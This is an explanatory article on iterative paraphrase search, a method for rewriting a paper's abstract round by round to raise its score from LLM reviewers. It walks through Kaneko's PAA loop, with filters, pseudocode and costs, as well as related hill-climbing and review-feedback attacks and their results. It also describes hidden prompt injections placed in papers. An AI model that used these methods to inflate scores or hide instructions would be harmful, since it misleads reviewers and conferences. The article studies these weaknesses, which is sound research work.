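# Iterative paraphrase search against LLM judges: rewriting a document round by round to raise its automated score

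## What is an LLM judge, and why would an author search for wording it prefers?

Iterative paraphrase search is a method for raising the score that an automated grader gives a document. A large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes several versions of a passage, a grader scores each one, and the model gets the scored versions as examples for the next round. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) described the method for scientific peer review and called it the Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack (PAA). There, the document is a research paper and the passage is its abstract. Several other groups tested related rewrite-and-score loops later that year.

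An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate a text, usually with a number. An LLM judge that reviews and scores scientific papers is called an AI reviewer. Much of the research concerns AI reviewers because peer review has become hard to staff. In peer review, experts read a submitted paper and advise a conference or journal whether to publish it. AAAI, one of the biggest AI conferences, received about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 edition and more than 30,000 for 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

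### How a judge arrives at a number

Most AI reviewers are general-purpose models given a long prompt followed by the paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a typical one in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. They converted each paper from PDF to lightly formatted text, told the model to act as an expert reviewer, and gave it a rubric, the list of criteria and scales that a venue gives its human reviewers. For conference papers they used the rubric of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The model writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. It also gives marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating on a ten-point scale, where 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

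An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. So the rating at the end of the form depends on both the paper and the review the model has just written.

Scoring scales differ between venues, so the size of a reported gain depends on the scale used. Kaneko prompted AI reviewers with the official instructions of five conferences. One extra point is a quarter of the 1-to-5 range at ICML but only a tenth of the 0-to-10 range that Kaneko used for ICLR.

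The same paper can also get different scores from the same judge. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. One different word early in a review changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs can produce different reviews and scores. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one text that received ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.9, but an author who ran the judge once could have seen a clear rejection or a near miss. Both studies therefore average eight reviews when they report or compare scores. If the runs are independent, averaging eight of them reduces the random spread by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8) but doesn't eliminate it.

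Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers' scores correlated only weakly with human scores (r = 0.15) and much better with each other (r = 0.49). They also looked at 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector labelled AI-generated. The average human score predicted acceptance better than the average AI score (AUC of 0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the conference had far more human reviews, so a paper's human average will usually be based on more reviews than its AI average.

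The written part of an AI review seems to be better than the score. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and rated the AI ones better on every measure they could construct. A model can list a paper's real flaws and still be bad at turning them into a score.

### The author as attacker

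A threat model states who the attacker is, what the target is and what the attacker can do. In Kaneko's threat model, the attacker is the author of a submitted paper and the target is the AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues note that one paper at a top AI conference can change a career, which gives the author a motive.

The author needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit texts and read the model's output without seeing its weights or probabilities. Anyone with an account at an AI company has this kind of access to the company's models. The author normally can't test draft after draft on the conference's own reviewing system, but can search against a stand-in, a commercial model given the conference's public review form. This works only if the rewrites transfer, meaning that a rewrite found with one judge also raises the score given by another. Li and colleagues found that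 many of their rewrites did transfer to other models and prompts, though the success rate generally fell.

It is not unusual to consult a language model before submitting a paper. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) assumes that authors already revise their papers with LLMs. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a 2026 programme at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that gave authors AI feedback before the deadline. The organisers kept that feedback separate from the review process and intended it to improve the papers. A paraphrase search uses the same sort of tool to raise a paper's score instead.

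Li and colleagues write the author's problem as an optimisation. Let V(x) be the merit that a consensus of responsible human experts would assign to manuscript x, and f(x) the AI reviewer's score. The author looks for a new version x′ that makes f(x′) as high as possible, subject to

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is the ordinary noise in human reviewing. The new version must also read like normal scientific prose. The attack is possible whenever f responds to changes that V ignores. Nobody can compute V during a search, of course. Li and colleagues try to hold it steady by changing only the abstract and leaving the experiments, results and discussion alone.

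Kaneko's stricter condition is that the new abstract must be a paraphrase, a rewording that keeps the meaning. An abstract that leads with a different result might satisfy Li and colleagues' condition, by leaving an expert's verdict on the paper unchanged, without being a paraphrase of the original.

Two more terms come up constantly. In-context examples are examples placed in a model's prompt, from which it picks up a pattern without any training. In the search they are earlier rewrites with their scores, and the hope is that the attacking model (the one doing the rewriting) will infer what the high scorers have in common. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

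perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the ones before it. If every token had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. Natural text usually has low perplexity and garbled text has high perplexity, so an attacker can use a perplexity limit to throw out rewrites that a human would find odd.

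### Hidden instructions, typos and synonyms

A cruder way to get a good review from an AI reviewer is prompt injection, in which the author puts an instruction to the model inside the paper, asking for a good review. The instruction is often in white letters on a white page, so human readers don't see it, but it is still in the text that reaches the model. Conferences forbid this, but some now hide instructions of their own. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, also a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review. These instructed an LLM to use telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which would expose a reviewer who had pasted the paper into a chatbot.

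Kaneko argues that prompt injection is the wrong way to test whether an LLM judge evaluates well. Suppose a paper's score rises from 4 to 8 after its author adds a hidden instruction to praise it. The rise shows that the model follows instructions it finds in documents, but not whether it can tell good research from bad, because the instruction changed the input. If the claims stay the same and only the wording changes, obedience can't explain a higher score, so the increase must come from how the model evaluates.

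That reasoning holds only if the claims stay the same. Even then, some score changes caused by wording may be justified. ICLR's rubric includes a mark for presentation, and a clearer abstract might deserve a slightly better one.

Small corruptions of the text are another neighbour of paraphrase search. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested five established methods on AI reviewers, using papers submitted to ICLR. They first had the model review the clean paper and looked for strings that the paper and the review had in common, on the theory that these mark the passages the model attends to most. They then altered those passages and kept the version with the highest total score. Their examples all start from one sentence about a model used "in conjunction with" memory mechanisms:

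- Character methods turn "conjunction" into "conjufraction" or "c&onjunction".
- Word methods swap in supposed synonyms, so that "model" becomes "paragon" and "implicit" becomes "explicit".
- A sentence method changes the style of whole sentences, using a model trained to imitate the Bible.

Lin and colleagues report that their attacks succeed on 71% to 92% of papers in their main dataset, depending on the method and the judge. Their criterion for success is lenient. The judge gives eight marks from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and an attack succeeds if the sum rises by at least one point, so one mark going from 7 to 8 is enough. The attacks made between 25 and 69 queries per paper on average and kept the best result, so with a judge whose output varies from run to run, some would succeed even if the edits had no effect. The average gains were above the one-point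 minimum, at 2.4 to 4.7 points on the sum, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per mark.

These edits are also a poor test of wording alone, because some of them change the meaning. Replacing "model" with "paragon" produces nonsense, and replacing "implicit" with "explicit" reverses the claim. Yet the word-swapping method that produced the reversal averaged 0.98 on BERTScore, a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the practical maximum. Paraphrase search aims for fluent, typo-free text that a careful author might have written. It also differs from what Baumann and colleagues call paper laundering, in which an LLM rewrites the whole paper once, without search.

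### AI reviewing in late 2026

How much an author could gain depends on whether an AI score is used in the decision. In the largest official deployment, each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review in AAAI-26's main track received one clearly labelled AI review, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. Biswas and colleagues report that these reviews contained no scores or recommendations. An author who wanted to influence that system would have to search for wording that scores well with a substitute judge, then hope that it also softened the AI review and that the softer review swayed the people reading it. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered the survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

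AAAI considered manipulation. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) lists tests with adversarial inputs, along with repeated runs on the same paper to check consistency. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 edition. The AI reviews still include no ratings, and reviewers see them only after submitting their own.

Other venues are experimenting more cautiously. NeurIPS recruited reviewers for a 2026 trial and randomly assigned each paper they were reviewing to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended use of an LLM, or use with structured guidance. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* announced an opt-in experiment for 2026 in which AI reviews don't affect decisions. Agents4Science, a small conference for AI-generated research, went much further in 2025. Li and colleagues report that three LLMs reviewed each submission, and papers that scored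 above 4.0 went on to human experts. In such a system, a few tenths of a point can determine whether a human expert reads the paper.

Unofficial use of LLMs by reviewers probably gives authors a bigger opening. Using labels from the detection company Pangram, Baumann and colleagues estimate that 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, were AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. Unlike AAAI's reviews, these included ratings and were submitted as the work of human reviewers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use an LLM to disclose it and to supply the assessment they wrote themselves.

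ICML 2026 had two policies on using LLMs in peer review. Policy A banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them for limited help, such as understanding a paper, but not for assessing it or writing the review. Reviewers said which policy they wanted to follow, authors could insist on Policy A, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers accordingly, as ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, after catching reviewers who had broken the ban they had agreed to.

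*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey held afterwards, with 1,486 responses from a conference with over 17,000 reviewers. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it disallowed. A randomized comparison at the same conference found that the assigned policy had almost no effect on paper scores or final decisions. Because so many reviewers ignored their policy, that result is weak evidence about what happens to a paper's score when a reviewer has an LLM judge it.

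## How does the search work, step by step?

The first step in a PAA search is to choose a passage to rewrite, and Kaneko chose the abstract. It is short, so the attacking model has less to vary and the search is more stable. It also summarises the entire paper, and earlier research had found that review scores correlate strongly with the abstract's content.

### The PAA loop

In the first round, the attacking model gets the abstract and a plain instruction to paraphrase it while preserving the meaning. This prompt is zero-shot, meaning it contains no examples yet. The model answers it K times to produce K different drafts. Kaneko set K to 8.

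Two filters then remove unsuitable drafts. Call the original abstract x, and the k-th draft of round t x(t,k). A draft stays in the search only if

sim(x, x(t,k)) ≥ 0.85 and PPL(x(t,k)) ≤ 1.2 × PPL(x)

Here sim is the BERTScore similarity between two texts and PPL is perplexity. If the original has a perplexity of 20, a draft can go up to 24. Both filters compare each draft with the original abstract rather than the previous round's drafts, so small changes can't add up over many rounds to exceed the limits. The similarity limit is loose, though. Texts altered by Lin and colleagues' word-swapping, which could reverse a claim, scored well above it on average.

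Next comes the score. A script puts the draft into the paper's LaTeX source (the typesetting code in which most machine-learning authors write), compiles a new PDF and sends the whole paper to the AI reviewer N times. The draft's score is the mean of the N ratings:

s(t,k) = (1/N) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

Kaneko set N to 8 as well. Averaging reduces noise and also lets the search pick up smaller differences. Ratings on Kaneko's ICLR scale are two points apart, but the mean of eight ratings can change in steps of 0.25. The search uses only the overall rating and ignores the written review.

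A draft and its score together make a candidate. The candidate set of round t is

C(t) = { (x(t,k), s(t,k)) : x(t,k) passes both filters, k = 1, …, K }

After the initial round, the attacking model gets the original abstract, along with up to eight scored drafts as in-context examples and an instruction to learn from them and write a paraphrase that is likely to score higher. It learns about the judge's preferences only from these drafts and their scores. The model writes K new drafts, which go through the same filters and scoring, and the cycle repeats T times (32 in Kaneko's case).

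At the end, PAA returns the highest-scoring draft from any round:

x* = the draft with the highest s in C(0) ∪ C(1) ∪ … ∪ C(T)

PAA can therefore return a draft from round 5 even if every later draft scored worse. The original abstract isn't in this pool, and the algorithm never scores it. If every rewrite scored worse than the original, PAA would still return one of them, so it makes sense for an author to score the original too.

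Kaneko chose the settings on development papers separate from the test papers, trying values of 4, 8 and 16 for K and for N, and 16, 32 and 64 for T. For the filters, Kaneko tried similarity thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and perplexity ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5.

### A small invented example

Suppose an abstract consists of one sentence: "We propose a method for sorting satellite images that is 2 points more accurate than the previous best." Its perplexity is 20, so the limit for drafts is 24. To keep the example small, K is 3, N is 2, and the search stops after the initial round and one round with feedback. All the texts and numbers are invented.

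| Round | Draft | Similarity | Perplexity | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | A: "We present a way to sort satellite images that beats the previous best by 2 points in accuracy." | 0.95 | 21 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Initial | B: "Our method sorts satellite images 2 points more accurately than the previous best." | 0.94 | 19 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Initial | C: "Satellite pictures we sort, besting by 2 points in accuracy the erstwhile champion." | 0.87 | 41 | none | rejected |
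| 1 | D: "Our method improves accuracy in sorting satellite images by 2 points over the previous best." | 0.95 | 20 | 5, 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | E: "By 2 points, our method is more accurate than the previous best at sorting satellite images." | 0.93 | 23 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | F: "Our method sorts satellite images more accurately than the previous best, by 2 points." | 0.94 | 19 | 5, 5 | 5.0 |

Draft C is similar enough to the original, but its perplexity is far above 24, so it never reaches the AI reviewer. Drafts A and B get one review each, because Kaneko's algorithm averages several reviews only from round 1 on. The attacking model then gets both drafts with their scores, 4.0 for A and 5.0 for B. Its three new drafts all use the phrase "our method", which is in B but not in A.

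PAA returns D. The evidence for that choice is weak because D beat B by half a point, with only two ratings for D and one for B.

### What the search costs

The 32 rounds with feedback produce 32 × 8 = 256 drafts. Each gets eight reviews, making 2,048 calls to the AI reviewer, the figure Kaneko gives. The initial round adds 8 calls, one per draft, for a total of 2,056. If the initial drafts got eight reviews each, the total would be 2,112. These totals are upper limits because Algorithm 1, Kaneko's pseudocode for the procedure, applies the filters before scoring, so a rejected draft is not reviewed. The attacking model writes 264 drafts in all. The reviews within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another.

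Kaneko considers this amount of computation acceptable and compares it with that of two older attacks on language models. GCG needs about 250,000 passes through the model, and AutoDAN needs about 6,400 evaluations. The comparison makes PAA look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each of its calls has the model read a whole paper. The search still looks cheap, though. Li and colleagues report spending around $1 per conference paper on a search with roughly 120 reviews. At that rate, 2,048 reviews would cost about $17, but the price depends heavily on the model.

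### Earlier searches of this kind

The idea of giving a model its own scored attempts is older than PAA. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, called it Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO, and used it mainly to find instructions that help a language model solve problems. At each step, the optimising model gets the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and a few sample problems. It then writes eight new instructions. With one model on grade-school maths problems, "Let's solve the problem" gave 60.8% correct answers, and the best instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", gave 80.2%.

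Small differences in wording changed that model's results a lot. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", gave only 49.4%. PAA depends on an LLM judge being similarly sensitive to wording.

Yang, Wang and their co-authors also varied the parts of OPRO one at a time, and several of their results bear on PAA:

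- Sorting the examples from lowest to highest score worked better than the reverse order or a random one, possibly because the end of a prompt influences a model's output most. Kaneko's prompt lists the examples by candidate number.
- Showing the scores helped. The optimising model did worse when it got the same instructions in the same order without them.
- With a fixed total number of instructions to test, eight per step worked best overall among 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Fewer made the search unstable, and more left too few steps in which to use the feedback.
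- A temperature of 1.0 worked best. At lower settings the model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, and at higher ones it tended to ignore its examples.

They also tested whether the feedback was necessary. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, without feedback, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4% on the training problems. With feedback, and eight new instructions per step, the search reached 78.2% at its fifth step. However, scores on the training problems were often 5 to 20 points higher than scores on fresh problems.

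OPRO did not have to preserve an instruction's meaning, and it scored instructions at temperature 0, which removes most of the run-to-run variation. PAA adds the two filters, and its scores are much noisier.

A second forerunner came from research on getting chatbots to produce forbidden content. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which an attacking model receives its failed prompts, the chatbot's replies and a judge's verdicts, then writes a new prompt.

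### Previous round or best so far?

According to Kaneko's text, the attacking model gets only the previous round's candidates, but in Algorithm 1 it gets the K best found so far. If the invented example ran for another round, the attacking model would get D, E and F under the text's rule, and D, B and F under Algorithm 1.

Showing only the previous round gives the attacking model recent examples with a range of scores, so it can learn from the difference between drafts such as E, which scored 4.5, and D, which scored 5.5. But a strong draft drops out of the prompt after one round. If the next batch is poor, the model has only poor examples to work from and scores can fall, although the strong draft can still be selected at the end.

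If the prompt keeps the best K drafts so far, the search never loses a good example. But the examples may grow more alike from round to round, with nearly equal scores, until they contain little information about what separates good wording from bad. A mediocre draft that happened to get high ratings can also stay in the prompt for many rounds, whereas the previous-round rule would drop it after one. This is most likely to happen with drafts from the initial round, because their scores are single ratings and so are noisier than the later means of eight.

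Research on LLM-driven search in other areas somewhat favours the best-so-far rule. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of code optimisation, a model's next proposal was closer to the best solution in its history than to the most recent one. If attacking models behave the same way, the previous-round rule would have them work from the best of the latest eight drafts even when an earlier draft was better. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that strong models succeed mainly by refining good solutions locally, and its results contradict the idea that more exploration would help. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025), a study of algorithm design, methods that kept a changing population of solutions occasionally lost their best ones, which can't happen when a method always builds on the best. However, according to the same study,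 a search with too little exploration can settle early on a mediocre solution.

Many current systems choose the examples by a fixed rule set by a person. *EvoX* (2026) also searches for the rule, and it beat fixed-rule systems on most of its tasks. The choice of rule therefore probably matters for PAA too, but Kaneko tuned only K, N, T and the two thresholds.

The text and the pseudocode also set different perplexity limits. In the text, the limit is 1.2 times the perplexity of the original abstract. In Algorithm 1, the attacking model computes the perplexity of the draft given the original, and the limit is an absolute 1.2. A perplexity of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 83% per token, so this filter would pass only drafts that are highly predictable to the attacking model. The text's version is closer to the filter's purpose because it tests whether a draft reads about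 as naturally as the original.

### Hill climbing from the best version

Li and colleagues use a simpler search, known as hill climbing: keep the best version so far, try some changes, and move only if one of them scores higher. The original abstract is the first base. In each round the attacking model writes four rewrites of the current base, and the AI reviewer reviews each one six times. The rewrite with the highest mean rating becomes the new base if it beats the old one. If two rewrites tie, the means of their soundness, presentation and contribution marks decide, and after that chance does. Five rounds give 20 rewrites and 120 reviews. (One figure caption implies three reviews per rewrite instead of six, which would halve the number of reviews.)

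As the method section describes it, the attacking model never gets any scores. The ratings only determine which text it rewrites next, so it can't compare good and bad attempts or learn from losing rewrites. An appendix does contain a prompt with scored examples, much like Kaneko's, which also gives the model the passage's current score. The description of the main algorithm doesn't mention giving the model this information.

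Starting each round from the latest winner also lets the text drift, because five small shifts in emphasis can add up to a large one. PAA avoids this buildup by always paraphrasing the original. The search may also stall if a rewrite wins through lucky ratings and keeps that score, since later rewrites then have to beat an inflated score.

Li and colleagues ran this loop with three kinds of rewriting:

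- Meaning-preserving rewriting forbids the model to add, remove, soften or strengthen any claim. The attacking model itself then checks whether the new text is equivalent, and the search drops versions that fail. With GPT 5.4 Mini, this strategy used eight rewrites per round instead of four.
- The strategy they call Rewriting produces a new abstract from the old one and a summary of the full paper. The model can change the structure and emphasis but can't make claims that the paper doesn't support.
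- Overclaiming strengthens the way the abstract presents its contribution and removes unnecessary hedging. Despite the name, the prompt forbids invented results and asks for claims in proportion to the evidence.

Only the meaning-preserving strategy is a paraphrase search in Kaneko's sense.

### Using the written review

An attacker can't tell from a rating of 4 why the paper did badly. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a loop that uses the text of the reviews as well as the scores. (They are a different group from the one behind OPRO.) Their attack, which they call adversarial repackaging, covers the whole paper. The attacking model can rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it adds no unsupported scientific claims. It can rephrase or reorganise the descriptions of methods and results but must keep the facts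 the same. It can't change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

The loop starts with three reviews of the original paper. Each round then has six stages:

1. Profile: a model reads the reviews and the paper and lists the points that reviewers keep raising, with their frequency and severity.
2. Plan: the main attacking model matches unresolved complaints to a list of more than 20 editing strategies. It has to respond to the severe ones, avoid approaches that backfired earlier and leave alone anything that the reviewers praised.
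3. Edit and compile: a model makes the changes in the LaTeX source and produces a new PDF.
4. Review: the AI reviewer writes three new reviews.
5. Evaluate: another LLM judge compares the new reviews with those of the original paper.
6. Update: the new version replaces the best one so far if it passes the tests below.

In the evaluation stage, the second judge gives two numbers between −10 and +10. Δstrength is the change in how strong the paper appears in the reviews, and Δseverity is the change in how serious the criticism is. A new version has to meet three conditions:

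Δstrength > 1.0, Δseverity < 1.0 and Δstrength − Δseverity > 0.8

Suppose the strengths improve by 1.2 but the criticism gets worse by 0.6. That meets the first two conditions, but the net gain is only 0.6, so the version fails. A version that passes also needs a higher selection score than the current best:

selection score = 0.8 × mean rating + 0.2 × (Δstrength − Δseverity)

With these weights, a net gain of 4 in the review text counts as much as one rating point, so the loop can accept a version with a lower mean rating if the written reviews have become favourable enough.

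Yang and colleagues describe the second judge as distinct from both the AI reviewer and the attacking model. But according to their appendix, the judge was always Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three AI reviewers they attacked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the reviewer, it also rewrote the papers and judged whether the reviews had improved.

The loop runs for at most eight rounds. With one new version per round, that makes at most 27 reviews, including the three at the start but not the second judge's comparisons. Yang and colleagues describe PAA's two thousand calls as extremely costly. Their own loop can work with so few partly because the reviews give the attacking model feedback on what to fix. They also set the Claude reviewers' temperature to 0.1, so repeated reviews differ little. If the judge ran at an ordinary temperature, an author would probably need more reviews per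 version.

Using the complaints also takes the attack further from paraphrase. Rewording the same sentences can't answer a reviewer's objection that an experiment is too small, so one of the listed strategies is to present likely weaknesses as deliberate design decisions. This adds an argument to the paper without changing the experiment.

Hatzel and colleagues also feed back the written review, but they don't choose among versions. In their loop, Qwen3.6-35B reviews the paper and edits it in response, ten times. The same model checks that each edit is of an allowed type and that the text it replaces appears in the paper. If an edit fails the check, the paper stays unchanged for that round. Every other edit stays in, even if the next rating is lower, so a run can end with a lower rating than it reached earlier. This makes the attack weaker than a search that keeps its best result, but it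 also means that the final score isn't the luckiest of many.

| Search | What it changes | What the attacking model gets | Each round starts from | Result | Reviews per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko (PAA) | Abstract | Scored drafts | The original | Highest-scoring draft | Up to 2,056 |
| Li and colleagues | Abstract | The best abstract so far, without scores | The best version so far | The best version | About 120 |
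| Yang and colleagues | Presentation of the whole paper | Reviews, scores and a record of earlier rounds | The best version so far | The best version | Up to 27 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Whole paper | The latest review | The latest version | The latest version | About 10 |

Yang and colleagues also ran PAA as a comparison for their own method, but with eight rounds of three candidates, which gives 24 drafts compared with 264 under Kaneko's settings. They also gave the attacking model the full reviews, which it doesn't get in Kaneko's version. Because of these differences, their PAA results are a poor guide to what the original algorithm would have achieved on the same papers.

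## How far do scores rise?

On ten-point scales, most headline gains from these searches are around one to two points. The studies edited different amounts of text, searched for different lengths of time and averaged over different sets of papers, so a bigger gain doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

### A long search on weak papers

Kaneko tested PAA on papers that AI reviewers had scored low. For each of five AI conferences (the 2025 editions of ACL, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), Kaneko collected 128 manuscripts for the test and 64 more for tuning the settings. All were public preprints from 2025 that used the conference's template but that the conference had not accepted. Kaneko checked this by hand in Google Scholar, other bibliographic databases and the conference proceedings. Some authors may never have submitted to the conference whose template they used. Kaneko then kept only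 manuscripts that the AI reviewers scored below half the maximum (below 5 on the ICLR scale and below 3 on the NeurIPS scale).

The AI reviewers were three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The same three also served as attacking models, along with OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, two smaller models that anyone can download. Kaneko averaged the results across three versions of the reviewing prompt, so the scores don't depend on one prompt's phrasing.

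These average scores include two for each commercial attacking model, because Kaneko ran it once with the full paper in its prompt and once with only the abstract.

| Conference (scale) | Original | Plain paraphrase | PAA with GPT-4o | PAA with Gemini 2.5 | PAA with Sonnet 4 | PAA with OLMo 3 | PAA with Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
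| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 4.5 / 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 / 3.4 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 / 6.4 | 5.8 / 6.2 | 6.0 / 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 / 5.3 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 5.2 / 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

For ICLR papers, plain paraphrasing raised the average score from 4.2 to 4.6, and PAA raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4. For the plain paraphrases, the model wrote as many drafts as in PAA but got no scores to learn from.

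The ICLR gain is the smallest of the five as a share of the scoring range. The best attack there gained 2.2 points, or 22% of the range. The best attacks gained between 39% and 45% of the range at AAAI, ACL and ICML, and 50% at NeurIPS.

In the NeurIPS row, some gains were large enough to cross a threshold used in practice. On that scale, 2 means reject, 4 borderline accept and 5 accept. Agents4Science followed the NeurIPS guidelines and sent only papers scoring above 4.0 to human experts. The manuscripts in Kaneko's NeurIPS set averaged 2.3 before rewriting. All three commercial attacking models raised that average above 4.0, while OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 did not.

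Kaneko concludes that PAA raises scores consistently. Of the 40 PAA averages in the table, 38 are significantly higher than the original's at the 1% level and 34 are significantly higher than the plain paraphrase's. The two that don't differ significantly from the original's are both Qwen 3's, at ACL and NeurIPS. Kaneko later says, about a plot of individual results, that every case improved under PAA, which is hard to reconcile with those two averages. If all 128 NeurIPS manuscripts had scored higher after Qwen 3's attack, the difference would have been highly significant. Either the plot leaves out some cases or the table lacks some significance marks.

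Kaneko also tracked the gain after each round of the search, and it rose over the 32 rounds for all five attacking models. Part of that rise may be automatic, because if the plot follows the best draft found so far, it can't go down. Still, the gap between 4.6 and the PAA scores at ICLR is too big to ignore. The next section covers how much of it comes from luck and how much from the feedback.

The experiment's scale is a bit puzzling. Five conferences with 128 manuscripts each, three AI reviewers and eight attacking set-ups make 15,360 searches. Each search uses up to 2,056 reviews, so the total is almost 32 million reviews of whole papers at most. Li and colleagues' costs would imply roughly $17 per search, or about $260,000 overall. Kaneko gives no total. If some combinations ran on fewer papers or with shorter searches, the averages in the table would rest on less data than the description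 suggests.

### Does it help the attacker to read the whole paper?

Kaneko gives incompatible accounts of whether attacks raise scores more with the full paper or with the abstract alone. According to the table's caption, the left-hand score in each pair comes from attacks with the full paper, and the right-hand score from attacks with the abstract alone. The right-hand score is higher in all 15 pairs, by about 0.3 points on average. If the caption is right, attacking models did worse with the full paper. But Kaneko writes in the discussion of the results that they did better with it.

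The labels are probably swapped. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 couldn't read PDF files, so they worked only from abstracts, yet their scores are on the left, with a dash on the right where the abstract-only score should be. If left means abstract-only, both the discussion and the position of those scores make sense.

A model given only the abstract can do little except reword it, while a model given the whole paper can also add results or terms from the body, which the similarity filter might let through. If the labels are reversed, the top ICLR score of 6.4 comes from attackers that were given the whole paper, and the scores for rewording alone are 5.2 to 6.0, a gain of 1.0 to 1.8 points instead of 2.2.

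### A short search for about a dollar

Li and colleagues ran a much smaller search in June 2026, with newer models and a stricter test for each paper. Their main set had 80 rejected conference papers: 40 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, half clear rejections and half borderline, and 40 AI-generated papers from Agents4Science. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each acted as both attacking model and AI reviewer. Most attacks tried only 20 rewrites of the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the paper's text.

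An attack counted as successful if eight reviews of the rewritten paper had a higher mean rating than eight reviews of the original, and a rank-sum test gave p < 0.05. This test ranks all 16 ratings together and calculates how often the new ones would rank so high if the rewrite had made no difference. In one example, a text's ratings varied between 3 and 5 before the rewrite and were 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5 afterwards. The mean rose from 3.9 to 5.1 and the two sets barely overlapped, so this would pass easily.

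Each paper was rewritten with all three strategies. When only the best of the three results counted, the attack significantly raised the ratings of about 38% of papers. The success rate exceeded 60% when any rise in the mean counted, but this is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because with noisy ratings the best of three attempts will often beat the original by luck.

Among the individual strategies, Rewriting succeeded most often, by a large margin with GPT 5.4 Mini and a smaller one with Gemini 3 Flash. When a strategy did raise the score, the gain was similar for all three.

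In their abstract, Li and colleagues report average gains of +1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and +0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, but these averages cover only the successful attacks and leave out about 62% of papers. An author deciding whether to run the attack doesn't know beforehand if it will succeed, so the average over all papers is more relevant. If the success rate was 38% with both AI reviewers and the remaining papers gained nothing on average, the overall gains would be about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.33 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The real averages could be somewhat higher, since the scores of some remaining papers also rose, though not significantly.

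Another reason to treat the published averages with care is that a small rise usually fails the test when there are only eight reviews on each side. The papers that pass will therefore have large measured rises, whatever the typical effect is.

Successful attacks raised scores most when the original review clearly rejected the paper. In those cases, a rating of 3 could become a 6, just above the acceptance threshold. Li and colleagues show one paper that made this jump after a rewrite under their meaning-preserving strategy.

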